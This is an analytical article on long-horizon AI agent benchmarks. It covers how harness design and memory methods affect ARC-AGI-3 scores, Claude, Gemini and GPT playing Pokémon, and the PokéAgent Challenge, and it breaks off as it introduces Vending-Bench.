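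Action efficiency also measures only the experience part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It doesn't measure what a model learned beforehand, possibly from thousands of artificial games made to resemble the benchmark's. *ARC-AGI-3* lists such training among the things that could inflate scores. ARC Prize tries to guard against it by making the private games differ from the public ones.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it general intelligence

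In April ARC Prize described its human data as "the receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist. In September, when Astra closed the gap in action efficiency, ARC Prize declined to treat that as evidence that AGI had arrived. The two positions are consistent, although they look like a change of standard. If a general intelligence ought to be able to learn these games, a system that fails at them isn't one, but a system that succeeds has passed only one of many possible tests. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI.

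Astra hadn't fully passed by ARC Prize's own standard either. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. This requirement is debatable because people keep their memories from one move to the next without writing them down, so a harness that preserves a model's reasoning is arguably closer to the conditions in which people played.

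ARC Prize's other objection is that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, which would apply even to a perfect Standard score. In a shop, by contrast, customers change their minds and there are no levels to complete. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

Some evidence suggests that success at the games doesn't carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Office tasks are more open-ended than the games, but they also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this result which difference was responsible.

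## Experiments on memory in long runs

Every frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, and a model receives at least one character for each. In July 2026 ARC Prize's harness passed on no more than 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 42 frames. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that even the shortest games their agent reliably finished took medians of 157 and 213 actions. The harness has to remove something from the model's input well before the end of such a game.

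### What each remedy loses

Suppose a game has a bar that shrinks with every move, and the level restarts if the bar runs out, which takes 30 moves. At move 12, the agent crosses a striped tile and the bar refills. Level 1 takes only 20 moves, so the refill makes no difference. On level 5, at move 210, the shortest route to the exit takes 40 moves, so the agent can win only by crossing a striped tile on the way.

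Under rolling truncation, the harness drops the oldest messages, so move 12 is gone along with the rest of level 1. Truncation takes little compute and can't distort what it keeps, but it deletes the earliest moves first, and those are usually where a player learns the controls. Even so, an agent that uses it, The Duck from Tufa Labs, was among the winners of a milestone award in the 2026 contest. ARC Prize explains that The Duck keeps only its instructions and recent history so that it can play indefinitely.

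With compaction, the model replaces the old messages with a summary. At move 60 it might write: "Arrow keys move the block. Purple walls stop it. The white square is the exit. Levels 1 and 2 complete." This summary is accurate and thousands of times shorter than the record it replaces, but it omits the striped tile because the tile hadn't mattered yet. At move 210, the bar is too short, and nothing in the summary indicates that it can be refilled. The model may conclude that it has misunderstood the exit and start retesting things it had already worked out.

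Written notes carry the same risk, although the agent can make a note at move 12, while the refill is still visible. Notes can also be false, a risk that truncation doesn't carry. A note such as "Striped tiles are decoration" would be worse than no note, because it gives the agent a reason not to examine them. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent whose notes include confidence ratings, to stop weakly supported claims from dominating its play.

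Preserving hidden reasoning keeps the agent's conclusions and plans. A list of moves shows that the agent crossed the tile and that the bar grew, but not that the agent concluded the tile was a refill and planned to use it again. Without the reasoning, the agent has to work that out again. However, the reasoning takes up space, so a long run still needs compaction, and it preserves wrong conclusions along with right ones. Outsiders also can't read it, which makes failures harder to study.

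The last remedy is to store the complete record in a file outside the context window and let the agent search it. At move 210, a few lines of code could list every move after which the bar grew, including move 12. The file keeps everything, but the agent has to think of the right question. Fox and colleagues argue that the other methods require choosing what to keep too early, because the importance of some details becomes clear only later.

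### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by replacing truncation with compaction and keeping the model's hidden reasoning. The model also wrote only about a sixth as many tokens, partly because, according to OpenAI, it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

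Both scores come from the public games. The model's official score of 7.78 percent comes from the semi-private set, and Zeng and colleagues report it alongside the public score of 13.33 percent. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) compared the semi-private 7.8 percent with the public 38.3 percent and concluded that the harness raised the model's score about fivefold. On the same games, the increase was a little under threefold.

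OpenAI had an interest in the result, because it sells access to the interface that provides the two settings and recommends it at the end of its article. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, so GPT-5.6 Sol had little practice with the conditions in the official harness. Some of the low score, and so some of the gain, may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format rather than forgetting. Training a copy of the model to play without its old reasoning would separate the two effects, but that would be expensive and only OpenAI could do it.

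### The same model in both harnesses

ARC Prize has since run similar comparisons itself. It published the scores for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Faisal reports the other two models' scores.

| Model | Standard harness (percent) | Provider Adapter harness (percent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |

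The differences shrink as the Standard score rises, partly because scores can't go much above 97 to 100 percent. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's best result in each harness, and these results come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses used the same setting, the difference ranged from about 36 points at "max" to more than 80 at "low".

With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than its score in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. More reasoning before each move evidently did not make up for the lack of a record of earlier reasoning. At maximum reasoning, the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332, about a third less than the Standard run. On games solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used about half as many tokens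 and were 3.66 times as fast.

The harness can change which model comes first. In the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2's listed score of 97.72 percent presumably comes from the Provider Adapter harness. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra leads there, but the margin is too small to mean much.

A better harness doesn't account for all the progress between models, since scores in the Standard harness also rose steeply over the summer. But the comparison that spread most widely in September, Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, used different harnesses, and TNW admits it published the comparison without saying so.

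### A record the model can search with code

Fox and colleagues won first place in the paper track of the 2026 ARC Prize for the PRO-LONG harness. After every action, the harness adds the action, the agent's plan and the resulting board to a log file. The agent can search this file with ordinary programming tools. The instructions are only about 30 lines long, and no part of the harness filters what goes into the log.

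The researchers compared the same coding agent with and without the log. The agent without the log was a strong baseline because it could run code, save files and write notes. With GPT-5.5, this baseline ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where retained reasoning and compaction are standard. It averaged 24.0 percent on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, and adding the log raised the average to 41.2 percent. The searchable log therefore seems to have added 17 points on top of retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings OpenAI had recommended.

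To find out which tools mattered, Fox and colleagues kept the log and added the tools one group at a time.

| What GPT-5.5 could do with the log | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1 |
| Also search for text patterns | 27.2 |
| Also run Python | 38.3 |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2 |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than the agent with no log and a full set of tools, so storing everything is not enough. Some logs exceeded 320,000 lines, which would fill the context window many times over. The biggest gain came with Python, which lets an agent analyze the record in ways that a simple text search can't. But Python also helps with planning moves, so not all of that gain comes from better memory.

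Another experiment deleted all the agent's own files after every call to the model. Without the log, GPT-5.5's score fell from 24.0 to 19.9 percent. With the log, it hardly changed, from 41.2 to 40.7 percent. The agent without a log had been using its notes as a substitute, and 59 percent of its tool calls went to managing its files, compared with 19 percent for the agent with a log.

The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show everything the player needs to know. In *m0r0*, the player steers two blocks through a maze-like space. GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2 percent without it. In *cd82*, the paint-dipping game, the board shows nearly everything, and the agent did well with or without the log. In ARC Prize's study, GPT-5.5 had mistaken *cd82* for a simulation of sand. Its success in Codex without a log suggests that a failure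 that looks like bad reasoning can depend on the harness, though access to code may explain the difference as well as memory does.

*NetHack*, the dungeon game in which language models had barely made progress in 2024, tests much longer memory. A character's death ends the game permanently, so Fox and colleagues let an agent play five games in a row and carry its log from one to the next. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got equally far would win. In the first game, the log made only a modest difference. After five games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3 and 5.1 percent. All five games started from the same random seed, so the agent may have benefited from knowing the dungeon as well as from understanding why it had died.

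An outside team has since used the method with a stronger model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The company compares this with the model's official score of 30.16 percent, but the official score is for the semi-private games, and the 25 games appear to be the public ones. The harness therefore probably adds less than the 70 points the post implies.

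### Did earlier models gain less?

The evidence mostly suggests that older models can also make use of a better memory. Fox and colleagues tested PRO-LONG on the public games with GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it raised all three models' scores by between 15.7 and 21.0 points. Opus 4.6 scored 42.4 percent with the log. At launch, it had scored 0.50 percent on the semi-private games without tools.

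Some harnesses helped very little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists public scores for many harnesses, most of them reported by the teams themselves. ARC Prize's own entry from May 2026, OpenClaw with memory and code tools, scored 5.2 percent. A month earlier, an agent called TELL, which collects confirmed facts in a single notes file, had scored 43.9 percent. The leaderboard doesn't always include the model a harness used, so it's unclear from these scores how much of the difference was due to design. Still, OpenClaw's result shows that giving an agent a memory tool doesn't guarantee a high score.

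The results are more mixed for models from 2025, as the *lmgame-Bench* scores for *Sokoban* and *2048* showed. A model that misreads the board will store those errors in its memory, so better memory can help it only after its perception improves.

### Full windows and repeated summaries

A model can perform worse as its record of a run grows, even when the record still fits in the context window. Researchers call this context rot, after a 2025 report by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber on how longer inputs affect language models. Fox and colleagues cite that report and the 2024 paper *Lost in the Middle* as evidence of the effect. Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 should be a bad case, because the window fills with dozens of boards that differ in only a few cells, and the model has to use the right one.

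In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) put texts far too long for any context window into folders and let coding agents search them with ordinary file tools. Across several benchmarks, one with a collection of up to three trillion tokens, the agents beat the best published results by 17.3 percent on average. The earlier systems differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context rot. But it suggests that a model can use a text well without having all of it in its window.

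In the games, a full context window seems to do less damage than a missing fact. Fox and colleagues made Codex compact its record at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. This should have helped GPT-5.5 with the log a great deal if crowding were a serious problem, but its score rose only from 41.2 to 44.3 percent, which is within the margin of error. Kimi K3's score with the log changed by at most 0.3 points when the limit fell from 1 million tokens to 100,000. OpenAI likewise says only that a fuller window "can slightly impair performance".

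The agents without a log got worse when the limit was lowered. GPT-5.5's score fell with every reduction, and Kimi's dropped by more than five points. With a lower limit, an agent summarizes more often and also sees less of the original record, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the decline. Most of the lower limits also had only one run each, and results vary a lot between runs. Even so, the agents that could look up the original moves were unaffected, and this contrast is what one would expect if summaries lose information.

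Repeated summarizing should be worse than a single summary, since each new summary is based on the last one and not on the events. If each summary keeps a given fact 95 percent of the time, the fact has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten summaries (0.95 to the power of 10). Once an error enters a summary, such as the claim that striped tiles are decoration, the next summary will probably repeat it, and by then the agent no longer has the frame that would prove it wrong. It is much less clear how often this happens in real runs. To measure it, researchers would have to compare each summary with the full record, which a harness like PRO-LONG already saves.

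### Hidden ability or missing ability

One reading of these experiments is that the models could play the games all along, and the official harness hid this ability. The model itself is the same in both harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games in the harness by Zeng and colleagues. As with their Claude result, reruns and the choice of games inflate that figure, but the model must still have worked out the rules. NVIDIA says more generally that the surrounding system determines how effectively a model's capability turns into "sustained autonomous progress".

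The other reading is that choosing what to remember is part of the ability being tested. The Standard harness passes on whatever a model writes in its visible notes, and a player who understood the game would write down the striped tile. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues list memory management alongside reasoning, planning and tool use as abilities that long tasks depend on. Models have also become much better at managing memory, as Astra's compact notes show, and it would be odd to blame the harness alone for a problem that better models can overcome.

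ARC Prize has not always included memory in its descriptions of the test. In September it listed four abilities that the games measure: exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In December, according to Faisal, the organizers described the toolkit as goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration.

Much of the disagreement depends on when a model must choose which information matters. In the Standard harness, it must predict at move 12 what it will need at move 210. With a searchable log, it can wait until move 210 to look up what it needs. Both require judgment, but the first also requires something close to foresight. Human players did not need that foresight, because they remembered the striped tile without deciding to. A low score in the Standard harness therefore shows a real weakness, but not necessarily the inability to learn new games that people took it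 to show.

The first reading also fits some models better than others. Astra closed almost the whole gap once its record was kept, so little was left to explain. GPT-5.5 had a complete record and the tools to search it, but still averaged less than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Its best of five attempts at each game averaged 60.1 percent, so it could solve many games that it usually failed. A lack of memory can't explain its failures on the other attempts, because its record was just as complete then.

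A relay of human players would help to settle how demanding the Standard harness is. Each player would see the current board, read the previous player's notes, make one move and leave. If people's scores fell as far as the models' did, the harness would require a skill that people also lack. If the relay did nearly as well as one person playing alone, the models' poor notes would look much more like a lack of understanding.

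## Claude, Gemini and GPT playing Pokémon

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a few hundred moves. One of Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red* lasted about 230,000 steps, so Claude had to keep almost everything it learned in notes and summaries. David Hershey started the project at Anthropic in 2024 to see how Claude would handle a long task alone. The Information reports that Claude 3 Sonnet couldn't get the game going and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did only a little better. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it promoted the game as a new test of AI models, and viewers could watch Claude play on the video site Twitch.

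### What the game asks of a player

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are almost the same game. The player walks around a world of square tiles, seen from above, and catches creatures to train for turn-based battles. The player has to earn a badge from each of eight gym leaders, cross Victory Road, a cave with boulder puzzles, and then beat five final opponents. The game waits for every move, so players can take as long as they need.

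Much of the difficulty comes from errands that depend on one another. For example, small trees block some paths, and only the move Cut removes them. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the player has to complete a quest aboard a ship to get the move, catch a Pokémon that can learn it, put that Pokémon on the team and teach it the move. The Safari Zone, a park where the player gets two more necessary moves, charges an entry fee and ends each visit after 500 steps. The player also has to find a key in each of three large buildings to progress, including the eleven-floor Silph Co. office tower.

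### What each harness supplied

The best-known runs used three different harnesses. The table combines descriptions from Karten and colleagues, *Gemini 2.5*, and *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) by Joel Zhang, the independent developer of the Gemini harness. All three harnesses changed later.

| Aid | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with walkable tiles marked | Screenshot with a grid | Screenshot |
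| Data from the game's memory | Location, team | Location, team, type of each tile | Location, team, money, tile colors |
| Map | None | Text map that filled in as Gemini explored | Map the model drew itself |
| Path-finding | Tool that walked to any visible spot | Second copy of Gemini that planned routes | None |
| Memory | Note files and summaries | Summaries and a list of goals | Notepad and a list of goals |

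Gemini had the most help. Its map labeled each explored tile by type, such as water, ground or cuttable tree, and counted how often Gemini had stood there. Every 25 turns, another copy of the model criticized its play and flagged likely hallucinations. The path-finder was also a copy of Gemini, which planned routes by reasoning through a search procedure. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes Claude's tool as arguably better, because it also moved the character along the route. A commenter there disagreed, because Claude's tool could only reach places already on the screen, while Gemini's could plan a route halfway across the map.

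Zhang defended the map by saying that people build one in their heads as they play and language models can't yet do so. That is a fair reason, but a model given a map no longer has to show that it can keep track of where it has been. Zhang asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, when a reader asked why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

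The Gemini harness took so much information from the game's memory that the pictures hardly mattered. Zhang removed them for one part of the game, and Gemini played about as well as before. Gemini's first run is therefore a useful check on the perception explanation. Gemini had the scene as text and still needed 813 hours, about thirty times as long as an average person. Some of that time went on slow computing, and a map written as text is also hard to read. But Gemini also needed 17 attempts to get what it needed from the Safari Zone, which requires planning a route within a limit.

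### From three badges to a finished game

| Period | Model and game | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red* | Three badges | Over 200,000 steps |
| March to May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* | Finished | About 106,500 steps, 813 hours |
| From May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, second run | Finished | 36,801 steps, 406.5 hours |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI's o3, *Red* | Finished | About 18,000 steps, 388 hours |
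| August 2025 | GPT-5, *Red* | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| From late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, *Red* | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road | About 230,000 steps |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, *Red* | Stuck in Victory Road | 30,000 steps to get there |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, *Red* | Finished | 325 hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | Finished | Just over 50 hours |

The step counts are only a rough guide, because a step could be one button press in one project and a long sequence of presses in another.

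Claude 3.7 Sonnet won its three badges in about 35,000 actions in Anthropic's own test, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*. On the public stream, it took more than 200,000 actions and got no further. Gemini overtook it within weeks, but Zhang was still building the harness and changing it to fix problems as they came up. The path-finder, added in mid-April, got Gemini through a maze it had been unable to solve. Zhang also added another copy of Gemini to handle boulder puzzles, after Gemini had solved two of the four in Victory Road by itself and was making slow progress on the rest.

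For Gemini's second run, Zhang left the harness unchanged. Gemini finished in half the time of the first run and got through the Safari Zone in five attempts. Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the harness may not explain all of the improvement. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse with the same harness and often failed to find even simple paths.

Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet had. Opus 4.5 got further at the end of 2025, though it was stuck for much longer than any person would be. It took 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co. and then more than 50,000 to get through the building. The Safari Zone took about 8,000 steps, but the mansion on Cinnabar Island took 112,000. Silph Co. and the mansion account for about 70 percent of the run. Opus 4.6 got to Victory Road in an eighth of the steps and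 then stayed there for months, until Opus 4.7 replaced it and won.

By then Gemini had been finishing games with less and less help. In about March 2026 it finished *Blue* without the map, the two specialist copies or the data on which tiles were walkable, although it could still write Python programs to find its way. Zhang also ran something close to a controlled comparison, described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, in which the two models raced through the same game in the Gemini Plays Pokémon harness. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden last opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four. Each model played once, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

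### A run with screenshots alone

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, from raw screenshots. Fable 5 had no map, no navigation tool and no data from the game's memory. It finished an hour faster than GPT-5.5 did with a heavy harness. An average person needs about 30 hours. Anthropic released only short edited videos and did not release the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts.

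Qingze Hu, an independent developer, built a harness to match the description. Each turn, it sends the model one screenshot and the model's own notes, and the model presses buttons or rewrites the notes. After every 20 turns, the model summarizes the recent history and the harness discards the rest. Hu reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns and about six hours, at a cost of $65.40. Eight badges at that pace would take about 48 hours, which makes Anthropic's claim plausible, though Hu stopped soon after the first badge.

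The harness can't explain this success, because it gives so little help. With the same harness, game and number of actions, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got only halfway through the forest before the first gym, according to *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*. In early 2025, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed an overlay to make sense of the screen and had to work out its position again after every move, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. It also couldn't hear the game, so it missed the sound that tells players they have walked into a tree. Without an elaborate harness, models from all three companies had trouble just leaving the bedroom where the game begins.

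### The key card that Claude ignored

The key card in Silph Co. lies on the ground, drawn as a small ball like any other item. Opus 4.5 had somehow come to treat items on the ground as worthless, and it usually overlooked them. It spent weeks checking and rechecking the building's floors. The few times it noticed the card, it often mistook it for an irrelevant character. It eventually picked the card up on a trip that looked no different from the others.

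Poor vision explains part of this, but the harness put a small text label on characters and items, so even a model that couldn't make out the picture had a reason to walk over and press a button. Weak memory probably explains why Claude searched the same floors so often, but not why it walked past the things it found there. A person who had searched a building for an hour would start picking up everything, because trying takes almost no effort. Claude could have tested its false belief the same way, but for weeks it didn't.

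Other incidents in the same run suggest that what Claude noticed depended on what it was looking for. A tree blocked the way to the fourth gym leader. Claude walked past it without mentioning it while looking for an open path, then spotted it on the way back minutes later, after giving up that search. A vision encoder usually processes a picture the same way whatever the task, so the difference more likely arose in the language model. Claude spent about 8,000 steps around this gym, some of them trying to cut through the roof. It gave up, spent 13,000 steps elsewhere, and found the right tree almost as soon as it returned.

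Opus 4.7 also had trouble in Silph Co., where it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out where to use the card. But it soon left to do something else and solved the problem on a later visit, so the mistake didn't hold it up for weeks.

### The switch in Victory Road

To cross Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto floor switches, which look like round marks on the tiles. The viewers who chronicled Claude's runs believe that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see them. Opus 4.6 solved its first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had too many possible positions for that, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch. Opus 4.7 saw the switches without using its new zoom tool, and it finished the game. The chroniclers attribute its success to better vision.

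Another close observer of the runs thinks that both older models could see the tile, but that Opus 4.6 usually took it for decoration or an item and gave it little attention. Occasionally it identified the tile as a possible switch and pushed the boulder onto it on purpose. Once it wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with later puzzles. But it rarely looked for a likely tile before it started pushing. When the idea came up, it would turn to something else on the screen, such as a ladder.

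The observer compares Claude with a child playing in the 1990s, who wouldn't have known what a switch looked like either. But by this point in the game, the child would know what an item looks like and could tell that the switch wasn't one. Someone looking for a place to put a boulder would surely then try the one tile that differed from the rest. The observer therefore attributes the failure mainly to poor reasoning, and partly to weak visual memory.

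If the observer is right about the note, Opus 4.6 must have been able to see the switch, because it had described one. But a model with weak vision might recognize a tile on one visit and miss it on the next, and it would also be less confident when it did recognize the tile, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Opus 4.7's win doesn't show which is right, because that model was also quicker to change tactics when it was stuck.

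Gemini's run offers some evidence here, because Gemini got the boulder puzzles as text and still slowed down after solving two of them. A separate copy of the model did better when Zhang gave it only the puzzle, an explanation of boulder physics and instructions for checking a solution. It solved some complex puzzles on the first try. In one puzzle, Opus 4.7 had the switch in both its notes and its saved screenshots, but still took nearly a day to realize that it should keep pushing the boulder left. This supports the observer's view, since a model that sees the switch can still get badly stuck, but it doesn't show how well Opus 4.6 saw.

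A simple experiment could settle whether Opus 4.6 spent months in the Victory Road cave because it failed to see the switch or because it reasoned badly. Someone could show it a few hundred saved screenshots from the cave and ask which floor tile looks different from the others. If it answered correctly nearly every time, the problem would be its reasoning. A second set of trials could tell the model where the switch was and test whether it solved the puzzle.

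### Notes that were missing or wrong

Opus 4.6 later deleted its description of the switch while tidying its notes. This simple memory failure resembles the earlier deletion of the Mt. Moon notes. A searchable record of the run might have prevented the loss.

Wrong notes did more lasting damage, and a bigger notebook would only have held more of them. In the Cinnabar mansion, pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which barriers were open in each switch state, and it kept recording wrong conclusions. It then followed those notes back along routes that didn't work.

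Gemini's worst delusion came from the remake of *Blue*. In both games, a thirsty guard blocks a road. In *Blue*, the player gives the guard a drink from a vending machine, but in the remake the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in *Blue*. Gemini spent many hours of *Blue* looking for the tea. *Gemini 2.5* calls the general problem "context poisoning". A false statement gets into the model's goals and summaries, each copy seems to confirm the others, and the model keeps repeating it whatever the screen shows.

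In an early run by Hu, a small model wrote a false note that all movement directions failed, then relied on it instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu later added an instruction to treat notes as guesses and retest them. Karten and colleagues describe the same pattern in Claude models as a "memory corruption cascade", in which one false statement sends the model down wrong paths for a long time.

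Later Claude models kept much better notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three badges. Opus 4.5 left the Safari Zone without an item it needed, realized this much later and followed its notes straight back. Good notes made Claude look almost competent for long stretches. But Claude wrote down what it believed, so the notes helped only as far as those beliefs were right or it kept checking them.

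### Luck, moving harnesses and walkthroughs

Nearly all these comparisons rest on one run per model, and runs vary a great deal. Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts, depending on which way it happened to wander. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a proper comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which would take about a year, and the models would be out of date by then. *Research Notes* also reports that 50,000 steps just to get Claude through Mt. Moon would have cost about $1,500, which its author was unwilling to spend.

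Luck may have helped Opus 4.7 too. Earlier Claude models, when confused, used Dig, a move that lets a player escape from a cave, and this reset the puzzles they were solving. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches the move. One viewer considered this important, while another thought Dig would only have slowed the model down, because it kept good notes and could quickly solve the same puzzle again.

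Hershey changed Claude's harness between models, adding tools for Opus 4.7 but also removing some hints about the visuals and a second copy of Claude that had criticized the first one's play. Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses in one step, so its step count looks better than it should. One viewer suspected that it had pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

The models' training data also included walkthroughs. At turn 78 of Hu's *FireRed* run, Fable 5 wrote down its next opponent, the next city to visit and the item it would collect there, "Oak's Parcel". It received the parcel 141 turns later. Hu had told the model not to rely on remembered knowledge, and its notes used the English names even though the game was in Chinese.

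Hu then tried the same model on a Chinese version of *Pokémon Crystal*. Fable 5 knew the general route but never got past the first road in 763 turns, although Hu's log shows it testing the gaps in a ledge sensibly. Hu concludes that the model's fluency depends on how detailed its memory of a game is, not on how well it sees. That may be right, but one failed run on another map is weak evidence, since the road may be harder to read from the screen. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) describes a run in a third game, whose story the model also knew in advance. It won the first badge in about 1,110 turns. Hu attributes the improvement to fewer restrictions on notes and button presses, which let the model write fuller notes and press more buttons per turn.

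Walkthroughs probably helped with the plot more than with the puzzles. Claude and Gemini had learned the order of events and roughly where important items were, but showed little sign of having learned how to solve particular mazes. What they had learned could also cause errors. Claude models kept mistaking one city's Pokémon Center for a shop because its roof was blue, like the roofs of shops in later games. Because the models had prior knowledge of the game, their wins are weaker evidence than they seem of how a model would handle an unknown game. Their failures are harder to excuse, because few tasks have more written advice available than finding the key card in Silph Co.

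Hu plans to test Fable 5 on a version of the game with a changed map and story, where a remembered route would lead the wrong way. The model may also have been trained on earlier runs. People who analyzed Anthropic's two *FireRed* videos found some reason to suspect this, but not enough to be confident.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues organized the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition held from July to November 2025, to compare systems on equal terms. In its speedrunning part, an agent plays *Pokémon Emerald* from the start to the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones. Each agent receives the screen and some facts about its team, but no data on items, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles. The game doesn't pause while the agent thinks. An average player takes 1 hour 22 minutes, and an expert speedrunner took 18 minutes.

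The organizers first tested five frontier models in their own harness, which included a path-finding program and specialist copies of the model for battles and puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, or 1.8 times as long as an average person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed the route, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Because the same model in the same harness can take three times as long on another run, a single streamed run can't support fine distinctions between models.

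Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six reached the end.

| System | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Heatz, first place | Language model wrote scripts, then a trained network took over | 40 min |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second place | Network trained by trial and error | 1 h 15 min |
| Anthonys, third place | Language model with a harness | 1 h 29 min |
| Deepest, fifth place | Language model with a harness | 2 h 4 min |

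The Heatz team had a language model divide the route into small goals and write a program for each. It then trained a small network to imitate the programs and improve on them through practice. The network found shorter routes and skipped unnecessary battles. It easily beat the average person, but only on the route it had practiced. Deepest needed 649 steps, against 1,608 for Heatz, but took longer because its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned before each step. Ranking by time therefore puts slow reasoning at a disadvantage that it didn't have in the streamed games.

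The other part of the challenge pitted agents against each other in battles. Reporters had described Claude as good at battles against the game's own opponents, which are easy. In the challenge, language models lost to programs built for battling, and all the top entries used trial-and-error training or systematic search. Some weaker models reacted to a small mistake in ways that made it worse. Qwen models sometimes got stuck checking whether water beats fire while the battle went on.

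Battle results were also hard to predict from other tests. Two underlying factors explain more than 90 percent of the variation in 83 models' scores on 49 benchmarks, but only 27 percent of the variation in battle scores. This suggests that skill at Pokémon battles is partly separate from what most benchmarks measure, although the comparison covers only 16 models.

The challenge holds the harness fixed, and its results show that the choice of model matters a great deal. The harness matters too, since the same kind of model failed almost completely without one. But the route ends at the first gym, long before the places where Claude spent months, so no agent had to find a key card or push a boulder onto a switch. Karten and colleagues expect to extend the milestones to the full game as agents improve. Running each Claude model through Silph Co. in that one harness would reveal much more about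 the old failures than the streams did.

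## Simulated businesses and loss of coherence

When Claude got lost in *Pokémon*, it may have been misreading the screen. Poor vision can't explain failures in a simulated business, because the stock list, prices and emails all arrive as text. Each decision is easy by itself, such as ordering more cola when a vending machine has three cans left. The hard part is making such decisions for months without losing track of what is on order and what the plan was. Every model also starts with the same money in the same market, so the results are easier to compare than those of the *Pokémon* streams.

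These runs are much longer than a context window, so researchers have to rule out forgetting before they blame a loss of coherence.

### A vending machine and $500

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, released *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early simulation of this kind, in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

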